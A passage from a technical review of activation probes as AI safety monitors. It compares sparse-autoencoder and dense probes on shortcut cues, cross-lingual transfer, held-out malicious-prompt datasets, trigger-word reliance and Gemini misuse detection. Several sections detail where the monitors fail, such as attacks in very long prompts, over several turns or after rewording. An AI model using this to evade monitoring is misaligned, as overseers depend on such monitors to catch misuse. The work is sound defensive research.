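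| Numbers, dates and measurements | 6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory materials and equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The computing latent looks like a shortcut. It separates the English texts with an AUROC of 0.92, perhaps because sentences that don't mention a living room are more often technical, but does slightly worse than chance on the French texts. The laboratory latent, which o1 ranked last, has the highest French AUROC of the eight. The researchers suggest that its description may be poor or that the French test set may have a shortcut of its own. The correlation between o1's ranking and the ranking by French AUROC is only 0.17 over all eight latents, but 0.75 without the laboratory latent. Pruning with an unreliable ranking can discard useful latents along with the shortcuts, so the experiment may understate how much harm the shortcuts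 did.

The evidence for the second explanation is more direct. The researchers had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured how strongly the top-ranked latent fired on each translation. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The latent must still have fired on some of the French test sentences, since a latent that was always zero would score exactly 0.5. Similarly, the latent for "control group" separated the English texts perfectly but didn't fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. The researchers attribute this to the SAEs' training data, which were mostly English.

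Both latents are relevant to their tasks, and a person reading their descriptions would probably keep them, but they are too narrow. The capacity argument does not account for this kind of failure. In the constructed example, the true feature is equally strong on every text, and only the cues vanish or reverse. If the true feature vanishes too, a probe that uses only that feature drops to chance, while a dense probe can still use other directions that carry the concept. The dense probes in this experiment were trained only on labeled English text, yet they did better than the sparse probes on the translations, so the activations must have contained information about these phrases that carries over between languages and that the selected latents did not capture.

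One possible remedy is to use labels when training the SAE. Malandri, Mercorio and Serino, in *ProbeSAE*, work accepted for a 2026 conference, fine-tune an existing SAE to reduce the gap between sparse and dense probes. To the usual terms for reconstruction error and sparsity, they add the classification loss of a probe on the latents:

$$L = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0 + \beta\,\text{BCE}\big(\sigma(w^\top z + b),\,y\big)$$

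Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$, $z$ contains the latents, and BCE is the cross-entropy loss for the label $y$. The last term trains the latents to predict the labels. This could well produce a latent that matches the concept better, but English labels alone don't favor one that also works in French. The term also favors latents that predict the labels through a shortcut.

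### Shortcuts and wrong labels in the datasets

Several datasets in the collection have shortcuts that a single latent can reveal. One task is to tell human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text. A latent that mostly fires on full stops and other punctuation has an AUROC of 0.82 on this task, although its automatic description mentions statistical data and measurements. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, a difference that a probe reading only the last token is very likely to pick up.

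The dense probe had learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the logistic regression over about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. This method needs no SAE, but a dense probe gives only one score per token, which combines everything the probe has learned. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that the method might therefore miss a shortcut that is only the second or third most important feature. An SAE represents such features as separate latents, and tools for interpreting latents already exist.

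Text length is an even stronger shortcut in three other datasets, where the task is to recognise the topic of a news item. One length-sensitive latent scores about 0.99 on each. Another latent, which fires on strings of numbers, scores 0.78 at recognising headlines from the Obama years. A high AUROC on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned the topic.

The grammar dataset, CoLA, has a different problem. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text seemed to make many mistakes, but many of the sentences it fired on despite their "grammatical" labels looked ungrammatical to the researchers too. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict as the correct label. By this measure, 25% of CoLA's labels are wrong. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, human judges disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the language models may have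 been too strict about some sentences. A dense probe again led to the same discovery. Among the sentences labeled grammatical, those it most confidently classified as ungrammatical did mostly contain errors.

On the quarter of sentences that the models classified as mislabelled, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was far more accurate than the dense probe. But all three had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the single latent must have done worse on the other three quarters. Its low capacity kept it from learning the errors in its training labels and also, it seems, from learning some of the correct labels.

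### How the researchers revised a more favourable report

Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues had reached a more positive conclusion in 2024, in a post based on a two-week research sprint and just over 60 datasets. They reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes beat the baselines on about 40% of datasets. The researchers recommended that practitioners add SAE probes to their toolkit, especially for when labels are scarce or unreliable. They withdrew this recommendation in February 2025, in a notice at the top of the post.

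Part of the change came from measuring something different. The post counted wins, and a method can win often without helping on average. The post itself noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses in the same small-data conditions. It also used the SAE that most often beat the baselines on test data, although it gave the baselines a similar advantage by reporting whichever of them did best on that data. The quiver test chooses between methods on validation data. The researchers still used test AUROCs from the ordinary conditions to choose $k$ and the SAEs, but they relied on trends across many datasets and consider this only a slight leak of test data. In the final paper's experiment with wrong labels, SAE probes still won on many individual datasets but were no better on average.

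The other part came from stronger baselines. The post had presented the punctuation shortcut and the errors in CoLA as discoveries that SAEs made possible, but the researchers later found both with logistic regression. Attention pooling removed most of the apparent advantage of max-pooled latents. The researchers write that they wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives, but that promising results repeatedly faded when they tried hard to find a good alternative.

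A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* fairly objected that the final design puts sparse probes at a disadvantage by testing only one layer. A model may represent a concept with a few features at one layer and spread it over many at another. At the wrong layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, but a $k$-sparse probe can't. A reply accepted this in principle but doubted that it would make a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which makes the objection somewhat stronger. They have not reported results with the layer chosen separately for each method. Researchers can test other SAEs on the same tasks with the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package built from the study's code.

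### Recognising unanswerable questions

Changing the language is an unusually hard test for a dictionary trained mostly on English. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) kept to English and changed the type of question. The probes had to tell whether a question is answerable, a fairly abstract concept, and what makes a question unanswerable differs between datasets.

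They trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs short passages with questions the passages may or may not answer. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2, and the SAEs had about 131,000 latents. For most of the analysis, they built each SAE probe from a single latent and read its value before the activation function. They were therefore comparing a linear direction that the SAE learned without labels with one that a dense probe learned from SQuAD.

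On new SQuAD questions, the dense probe was about 90% accurate and the best latents about 80%. Heindrich and colleagues then tested both on four other datasets:

- IDK has passages and questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The unanswerable ones combine a question with the passage from a similar example.
- The equation set assigns values to two variables and asks for the result of a calculation, which in the unanswerable cases includes a variable without a value.
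- The celebrity set mentions an article about a named actor and asks for the actor's age. The answerable cases name one of 1,000 popular film actors, and the others use random combinations of common North American names.

At layer 31, several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations. On IDK, a few of the top latents matched the dense probe. The latents did badly on BoolQ. On the celebrity set, the dense probe did badly, but some latents reached considerable accuracy. Results at layer 20 were generally worse, and nearly everything failed on the celebrity set. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer much less reliable.

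The celebrity result is the most favourable to sparse probes, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that "answerable" means something different in the two datasets. In SQuAD, a question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. In the celebrity set, the passage never gives the actor's age, so a question is answerable if the model has information about the actor. A probe that had correctly learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer would classify every celebrity question as unanswerable. The dense probe may therefore have failed because it learned the SQuAD concept well.

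The second weakness is that Heindrich and colleagues compared several latents with one type of dense probe. Some latent in a group will usually do well on a new dataset, but identifying it requires labels from that dataset. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy, but it was generally not one that the search on SQuAD had selected. In-distribution accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which latents will transfer.

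Probes that combined up to five latents were more accurate on SQuAD than single latents, but on the other datasets they generally did no better than the best single latent, and sometimes did worse. Larger groups of latents more closely resembled the direction of the dense probe. Heindrich and colleagues see this as weak evidence that a dense probe learns a specialised direction made up of several more general ones.

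The dense probes were also unstable on new kinds of questions. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten of them on different random samples of 2,000 SQuAD examples. The probes' weight vectors pointed in very similar directions, and their accuracy on SQuAD differed little. Rewording the prompt in five ways hardly affected that accuracy either. On the other datasets, however, accuracy varied strongly from probe to probe, so a comparison based on a single dense probe could have favored either method.

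## Malicious-prompt detection with whole datasets held out

Heindrich and colleagues trained each probe on a single dataset, which may explain why their probes performed unevenly on others. Training a monitor for malicious prompts on many datasets at once should make it more robust. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password from the model, or prompt injections, which are meant to override the model's instructions and are often placed inside an email or a tool's output.

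### Why the source of a prompt gives away its label

The usual test for such a probe is cross-validation. One shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Every dataset therefore contributes prompts to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, splits the prompts by source instead. For each dataset $D_i$ in the collection $\mathcal{D}$, Fomin trains a probe $f$ on all the other datasets and tests it on $D_i$:

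$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\big)$$

Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, which leaves 17 tests. The procedure of holding out whole datasets comes from research on domain generalisation, where the aim is to train models that work on kinds of data absent from their training sets.

The data split matters a great deal because most of the 17 datasets contain only one class. Six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A probe that recognises an Enron email by its format can label it harmless without any information about the sender's intent. Some of the mixed datasets are lopsided too, such as BIPIA, a set of prompt injections that is 95% malicious.

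By a rough calculation from the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, a classifier that scored each prompt only by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of 0.97. An AUROC above 0.99 in cross-validation is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects malicious intent. The problem is worst when each class comes from one dataset, as in the in-distribution tests of *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of probes that rely on trigger words.

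Fomin also trained a logistic regression to predict which dataset a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 96.6% with SAE latents and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

### How much accuracy the probes lost

On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. The share of malicious-benign prompt pairs that it ranked in the wrong order rose from one in 250 to about one in eleven. On the other models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

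| Model | Cross-validation | Datasets held out | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Results on individual datasets varied widely around these averages. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7% for SafeGuard, a mixed set of attacks and ordinary prompts, but from 94.5% to 69.1% for Jayavibhav, another mixed set. The dense probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests without a jailbreak. Results on the same dataset also varied between models. On InjecAgent, where instructions are hidden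 in tool output, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin classified a prompt as malicious if it scored above 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets. An operator who meets a new kind of prompt has no labels for finding the best threshold.

Shifted scores can also lower the AUROC, because Fomin pools the scores from all 17 tests before computing it. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a harmless one 0.6, while a second probe, tested on a different dataset, gives 0.4 and 0.1. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, but in the pooled scores the second malicious prompt falls below the first harmless one. Only three of the four malicious-harmless pairs are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Pooling is hard to avoid when most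 of the datasets have only one class, because AUROC requires both. It also partly reflects deployment, where a monitor usually applies one threshold to all inputs.

David and colleagues, also at Zenity, repeated the test with 29 datasets and also reported the AUROC within each mixed dataset. The dense probe averaged 0.814, compared with 0.998 in cross-validation, so it also ranks prompts less accurately within a new dataset, and shifted scores don't explain the whole loss. Four other kinds of probe, which all read more than one token, averaged between 0.844 and 0.918. On one dataset of harmless tool conversations, each of the five probes flagged more than 97% of the prompts. Two of the attack datasets also consist of tool conversations, so the probes may have treated that format as a sign of an attack.

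The loss in accuracy also affects test sets that contain both classes. Fomin found a loss of 12.5 points on the mixed datasets alone, excluding BIPIA. The single-class datasets may still contribute to this loss, because they seem to have been in the training data of the probes tested on the mixed datasets.

Holding out one dataset may be too easy a test when a similar one remains in the training data. Fomin also held out entire categories of prompt, such as all harmful requests or all indirect injections, which lowered AUROC by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations and training on either one had improved accuracy on the other. But accuracy on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other indirect injections were also removed from training.

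### Dense, SAE and neural-network probes

Dense probes fail much more clearly in this test than in the DeepMind experiment, so another kind of probe has far more room to do better. Fomin compared the dense probe with a probe on SAE latents and with a two-layer neural network on the raw activation, all on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Probe | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy over all prompts | Average accuracy per dataset |
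|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.912 | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| SAE, all latents | 0.838 | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| Two-layer network | 0.841 | 80.1% | 79.7% |

Fomin treats the SAE result as direct support for Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes rarely beat dense ones. But the probes in that study used 16 or 128 latents, while Fomin's probe uses all 131,072 with L2 regularisation, so the experiment doesn't test whether a $k$-sparse probe would have generalised better to a new dataset.

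The SAE probe also used layer 27 instead of layer 31, because no SAE was available for a later layer. This probably didn't cause its lower accuracy, because a dense probe at layer 27 was 82.3% accurate on held-out datasets, slightly better than the one at layer 31.

The SAE probe was less accurate than the dense probe overall, but most of the difference comes from one dataset, BIPIA, where the SAE probe was 26% accurate and the dense probe 63%. BIPIA is the largest dataset in the collection and accounts for about 72% of the dense probe's lead in correctly classified prompts. Without it, the lead would shrink from 7.3 percentage points to about 2.4. The SAE probe also did much worse on the emails in LLMail and the password attacks in Mosscap, but it was ahead on nine of the 17 datasets, usually by a small margin.

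On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed, with the SAE probe 76.2% accurate on held-out datasets and the dense probe 68.3%. Both accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5. The dense probe's AUROC on Gemma was 0.920, higher than on Llama, even though its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. So the dense probe ranked Gemma's prompts well and lost accuracy mostly because the threshold was badly placed. The SAE probe's scores may have suited the threshold better without ranking the prompts any better. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, where Fomin compared both probes at the same layer, the dense probe was slightly ahead again, at 83.0% against 81.2%. But on that model the SAE probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, while the dense probe caught 28.7%.

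The neural network's lower AUROC should also be treated cautiously as evidence for the capacity argument. The network has far more capacity than the dense probe and its AUROC is 7 points lower, but its accuracy is almost the same. David and colleagues found that non-linear probes can rank prompts well within each held-out dataset even when their scores aren't comparable across datasets. Their network averaged an AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 when the datasets were pooled. Pooling may well account for most of the 7 points that Fomin's network lost. The extra capacity didn't help on new datasets, but there is little sign that it did much harm.

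### The retention score

To find out which latents depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the SAE probe's weights across the tests. Let $w_j$ be the weight of latent $j$ when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The latent's retention is the lowest ratio between the two:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

For example, a latent might have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and weights of 1.8, 2.1 and 1.7 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. The ratios are then 0.90, 1.05 and 0.85, and its retention is 0.85. If the three weights were instead 1.9, 2.2 and 0.2, its retention would be 0.10, because nearly all of its weight depended on the third dataset. A latent whose weight changes sign has a negative ratio.

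Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights are shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 are on Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the threshold. On Llama, it is 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with a threshold of 0.7. It also rises to 43% for the top 200 latents instead of the top 50.

Most of the shortcuts on Llama came from single-class datasets, six of them from Mosscap. Every Mosscap prompt is malicious and contains the same instruction to guard a password, so a latent that responded to that instruction would perfectly predict malicious prompts in training but be useless elsewhere. Other shortcuts are harder to spot because they look like real signs of an attack. Six of the 14 fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, and one of these kept only 3% of its weight when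 Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

A low retention score doesn't prove that a latent is a shortcut, though. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a latent that correctly detects this attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. When two latents fire on the same texts, weight can also shift from one to the other between training runs. And because the score is a minimum, a single unusual dataset can give a latent a low score. The score is still informative, since in a separate check the latents with high retention separated the classes better and fired more evenly across datasets.

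Fomin uses it mainly to explain individual decisions. A latent with value $z_j$ normally contributes $z_j w_j$ to the probe's score, and multiplying this by $r_j$ gives less weight to latents that depend on one dataset. This changed the list of the 20 most important latents for 98% of the prompts. Fomin didn't test whether people find the new lists more useful.

### Whether these shortcuts cause the loss

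In the abstract of the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Fomin presented the shortcuts as a way to understand why the classifiers fail to generalise. In the revised version, Fomin explicitly doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, because removing the 14 shortcut latents from the SAE probe on Llama only changed the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another.

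Fomin attributes this to other latents making up for the missing ones, which is expected with an L2 penalty. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a few strong shortcuts are responsible. It is much less informative about the many faint cues in the capacity argument, because more than 131,000 latents were left in place and only the top 50 were checked for shortcuts.

In a second experiment, Fomin tried to remove dataset identity directly from the activations. Fomin trained a linear classifier on the raw activations to tell the 17 datasets apart and took the 16 directions it used most, which are enough to hold all the differences between 17 sets of weights. Fomin then projected these directions out of the activations, setting each activation's component along them to zero, and trained the dense probe on what was left.

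Removing the 16 directions lowered the probe's accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points. Accuracy should have improved if the probe had been relying only on dataset identity in those directions. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss wasn't simply due to having fewer dimensions. Results varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the original probe's weight vector lay in the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

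Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with the safety signal, but does not claim to have proved that the two are causally entangled. Some overlap was inevitable with these datasets. The direction from the average AdvBench prompt to the average prompt in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, helps to distinguish the two datasets, and it also has to contain whatever distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The result would therefore look much the same even if the model kept harm and style perfectly separate, because the labels can't be used to separate harm from style.

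### Seven attempted remedies

Fomin tried seven remedies, including the projection. The changes below are in accuracy on held-out datasets, so one can't subtract them from the 8.4-point loss in AUROC, but none is large enough to matter much.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training: penalise a network if a second classifier can tell which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
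| Project out the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut latents to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The adversarial method was unstable. Its effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 13 points on BIPIA and a loss of 9 on Mosscap, and Fomin found no settings that both improved accuracy and gave consistent results across random seeds. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, so a better setting may exist.

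The three kinds of reweighting were unlikely to work because a single-class dataset has no minority examples to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their groups because they had such examples, including waterbirds on land. Mosscap has no harmless prompts, so the link between source and label stays perfect at any weight. Adversarial training is limited by the same link, since a network that removes information about a prompt's source must also remove much of the information that predicts its label.

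Specialised methods have a modest record elsewhere too. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test bed with seven datasets and nine algorithms. They found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, reached state-of-the-art results on all seven datasets. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing settings is difficult here because the labels that would identify the best ones belong to the held-out dataset.

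### Changing what the probe reads

Two later studies from Zenity kept the same training method but changed the input text. David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, read the activation at the end of it, and then removed the added text so that it wouldn't affect the model's reply. They designed this to protect the probe from typing errors, but it also raised the dense probe's accuracy on held-out datasets from 77.5% to 81.5%.

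David and Fomin then tested which part of the added text helps. They used 13 benchmarks and three models, and ranked each held-out set of attacks against the same pool of harmless prompts. Telling the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B", without explaining them, worked about as well. An irrelevant fact about the ocean had no effect on Llama's score. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, the share of attacks caught by Llama's probe rose by about 20 points with the real class names and fell by about 8 with "A" and "B".

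David and Fomin also compared the directions that separate each set of attacks from the harmless prompts on Gemma. Without added text, the directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18, so a direction learned from some datasets transferred poorly to the next. Adding a request to classify raised the similarity to 0.90. On Llama and Qwen, the directions were well aligned even without added text, so poor alignment can't be the general explanation for the loss on new datasets. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap.

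The other option is to change the data so that the source no longer predicts the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, point out that the words alone reveal the label in many public safety datasets, and they built pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, added harmless examples formatted like injections to their probes' training data. This cut the false-alarm rate on such examples from 92–98% to 3–16% across six models in familiar applications, a far larger effect than any of Fomin's seven remedies had on accuracy.

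## Dense probes that rely on trigger words and instruction formats

Fomin's results show that a probe can fail on a new dataset, but they don't identify the cues it learned instead of malicious intent. Editing the test prompts is a more direct way to find those cues. If researchers replace everything harmful in a prompt and the probe still flags it, the probe must be reacting to something else.

*False Sense of Security* applies this idea to dense probes on seven chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes are support vector machines, classifiers that fit the boundary with the widest margin between classes, and their input is the last token's activation at the last layer. Each training set contains up to 500 harmful prompts from one collection and up to 500 ordinary prompts from another. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from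 the same two collections.

The paper then trained probes on Alpaca and a set of harmful prompts, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. The probes classified 79% to 95% of Dolly's harmless instructions correctly but caught at most 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and in one case none. The phrasing of the prompts may explain this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe that had learned to associate questions with harm would miss nearly all of AdvBench.

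### What a word counter can do

The first of the paper's three studies compares the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use no activations. The classifiers count how often each word, or each sequence of two or three words, appears in the harmful and the harmless training prompts, and combine the counts into a probability. Their in-distribution accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

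This shows that word counts are almost enough to classify these datasets, but not that the probes rely on them. Only prompts whose wording suggests the wrong answer can distinguish a probe that uses meaning from one that relies on particular words.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. So a probe can learn more than vocabulary, at least on this task.

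### Replacing the harmful content

In the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each prompt with something innocent and kept the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A good probe should stop flagging the edited prompts, but across four datasets and three models, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.

GPT-4o then reworded the edited prompts to change their format but keep their harmless meaning, and the false alarms mostly disappeared. The table shows the results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class.

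| Model | Source of the prompts | Flagged after replacement | Flagged after rewording as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that the probes relied on how the harmful datasets phrase their requests. They may also have learned something about harm, but the paper doesn't report whether they still flag harmful prompts reworded in the same way.

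The replacements also produced some strange text. GPT-4o's instructions were to use words that sound or look like the originals, and they included "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". Few users would write that, so the false-alarm rate on real harmless requests could be much lower than the measured rate. Rewording may have helped partly by turning nonsense back into normal English.

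Changing the classifier made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units also classified only about 23% to 30% of the edited prompts correctly. Using a different layer didn't help either. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate in-distribution, which suggests shallow cues are enough to separate these datasets.

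### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The third study used the safe half of XSTest, which contains questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe questions.

The training data contained no hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look harmful. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary instructions, and XSTest was used only for testing. A rule that flags alarming words and the typical phrasing of a harm benchmark makes almost no mistakes on such data, so training gives a probe no reason to prefer a better rule. The three studies are therefore better evidence about this common way of building a training set than about dense probes in general. The DeepMind team's dense probe was trained with hard negatives and kept an AUROC of 0.999 on new jailbreaks.

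*False Sense of Security* also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. They classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset correctly, and the paper concludes that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, this test used the original prompts, which a classifier based on word counts can also classify well. Testing the models on the edited prompts and on XSTest would have been more informative.

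### Deleting the words that predict the label

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports an even larger failure, in which the AUROC of linear probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models after highly predictive words were removed. The paper therefore describes the probes as sophisticated keyword counters.

An AUROC of 0.10 means that the probe scores the harmless prompt above the harmful one in 90% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still carry plenty of information about the label, but with the wrong sign, so reversing them would produce an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the harmful prompts must score 1.8 standard deviations lower than the harmless ones on average.

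Losing keywords doesn't easily explain this. Suppose a probe did nothing but count keywords. If someone deleted the keywords from every prompt, all the scores would tie and the AUROC would be 0.5. If someone deleted them only from the harmful prompts, and a share $q$ of the harmless prompts still contained at least one, the result would be

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1-q}{2}$$

A value below 0.10 would require keywords in more than 80% of the harmless prompts, which is unlikely for words meant to identify harmful prompts.

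Deleting the words may itself have caused much of the reversal. A request without its key nouns and verbs is shorter, often ungrammatical and unlike ordinary training text, and a probe's score on it can move in either direction. Deleting the same number of unpredictive words from each prompt would test this. If the AUROC stayed near 1.0, broken grammar alone couldn't explain the reversal. Another test would be to replace the predictive words with neutral ones that keep the sentence intact. Neither control appears in the paper's abstract.

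*False Sense of Security* made nearly the second kind of edit, and its probes still flagged most of the prompts. If probes depended mainly on vocabulary, those flags should have disappeared. The two papers' results may differ because their training data contained different shortcuts, or because deletion did something besides removing keywords.

Removing trigger words can also make the labels wrong. A request for instructions on how to build a bomb is hardly harmful once the word "bomb" is gone, so even a perfect detector of intent would lose accuracy on such prompts. Its accuracy would tend towards 0.5, though, rather than 0.10.

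The paper's other test, a better one, pairs harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs. In a small pilot, training on such pairs, which are hard negatives, improved the probes substantially. This suggests that the standard probes were trained on few or none, though the abstract doesn't describe their training data.

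Neither paper tests a sparse probe, so neither shows that one would do better than a dense probe. A sparse probe might well do worse, because a trigger word or a fixed phrasing is a shortcut that a few features can capture, like the question marks in DeepMind's original data.

Other results are more favourable to dense probes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that a linear direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models and on three held-out harm benchmarks, using only 100 labelled examples per class. It also warns against trusting AUROC alone, because one deployed 9-billion-parameter classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

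### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If the model can recognise harm when asked, one remedy is to ask it before reading the activation, which changes the input but keeps the probe dense. In the experiments described above, David and Fomin added a 29-token instruction after the user's message. This raised the average AUROC on held-out attacks, even when the instruction used "A" and "B" as class names.

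The effects differed widely between datasets. On Llama, the instruction with the real class names raised AUROC from 80.9 to 91.1 on HarmBench and from 80.0 to 90.9 on deepset, a set of prompt injections, but lowered it slightly on Jayavibhav. An instruction to read the message carefully had almost no effect on average, yet it raised AUROC to 88.4 on HarmBench and cut it from 82.8 to 63.4 on Mosscap. David and Fomin consider this neutral instruction the fairer baseline, because any added text moves the position where the probe reads. Classification instructions beat it in 38 of 52 comparisons, a more modest gain than over no added text.

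At a 1% false-alarm rate, Llama's probe detected 24% of HarmBench without added text, 45% with the real names and under 5% with "A" and "B". This measure is noisy, but the Llama and Gemma probes did better with the real names than with "A" and "B" on all nine attack datasets.

Reading more tokens helped about as much as the instruction did. On Llama, a probe that reads one token averaged 89.8 without added text, while four kinds of pooled probe scored between 92.0 and 93.4. The instruction with the real class names added another 1.3 to 2.5 points to the pooled probes.

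David and Fomin argue that the result with "A" and "B" rules out trigger words as the source of the gain, since that instruction contains no attack vocabulary. The result rules out trigger words in the instruction, but the probe may still react to trigger words in the user's message. David and Fomin report no separate test on harmless prompts with alarming words, and they don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness. Their benchmarks consist of chat messages, so the method may work differently on tool output or long conversations.

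### What broke Gemini's misuse probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are difficult to identify by vocabulary because they share most of their terms with legitimate security work. The training data therefore included hard negatives written or selected by security experts, such as requests to explain a historical breach or review code for vulnerabilities. It also included harmless conversations about security that resemble the start of a gradual attack.

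The training set contained attacks in short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no very long prompts, known jailbreaks or attacks that Gemini had disguised as stories. The table shows error rates on test sets that all differ from the training data. The first four rows give the share of attacks missed, and the last three give the share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Test set | Linear, averaged | Attention | Attention, also trained on long prompts | Rolling attention |
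|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% |
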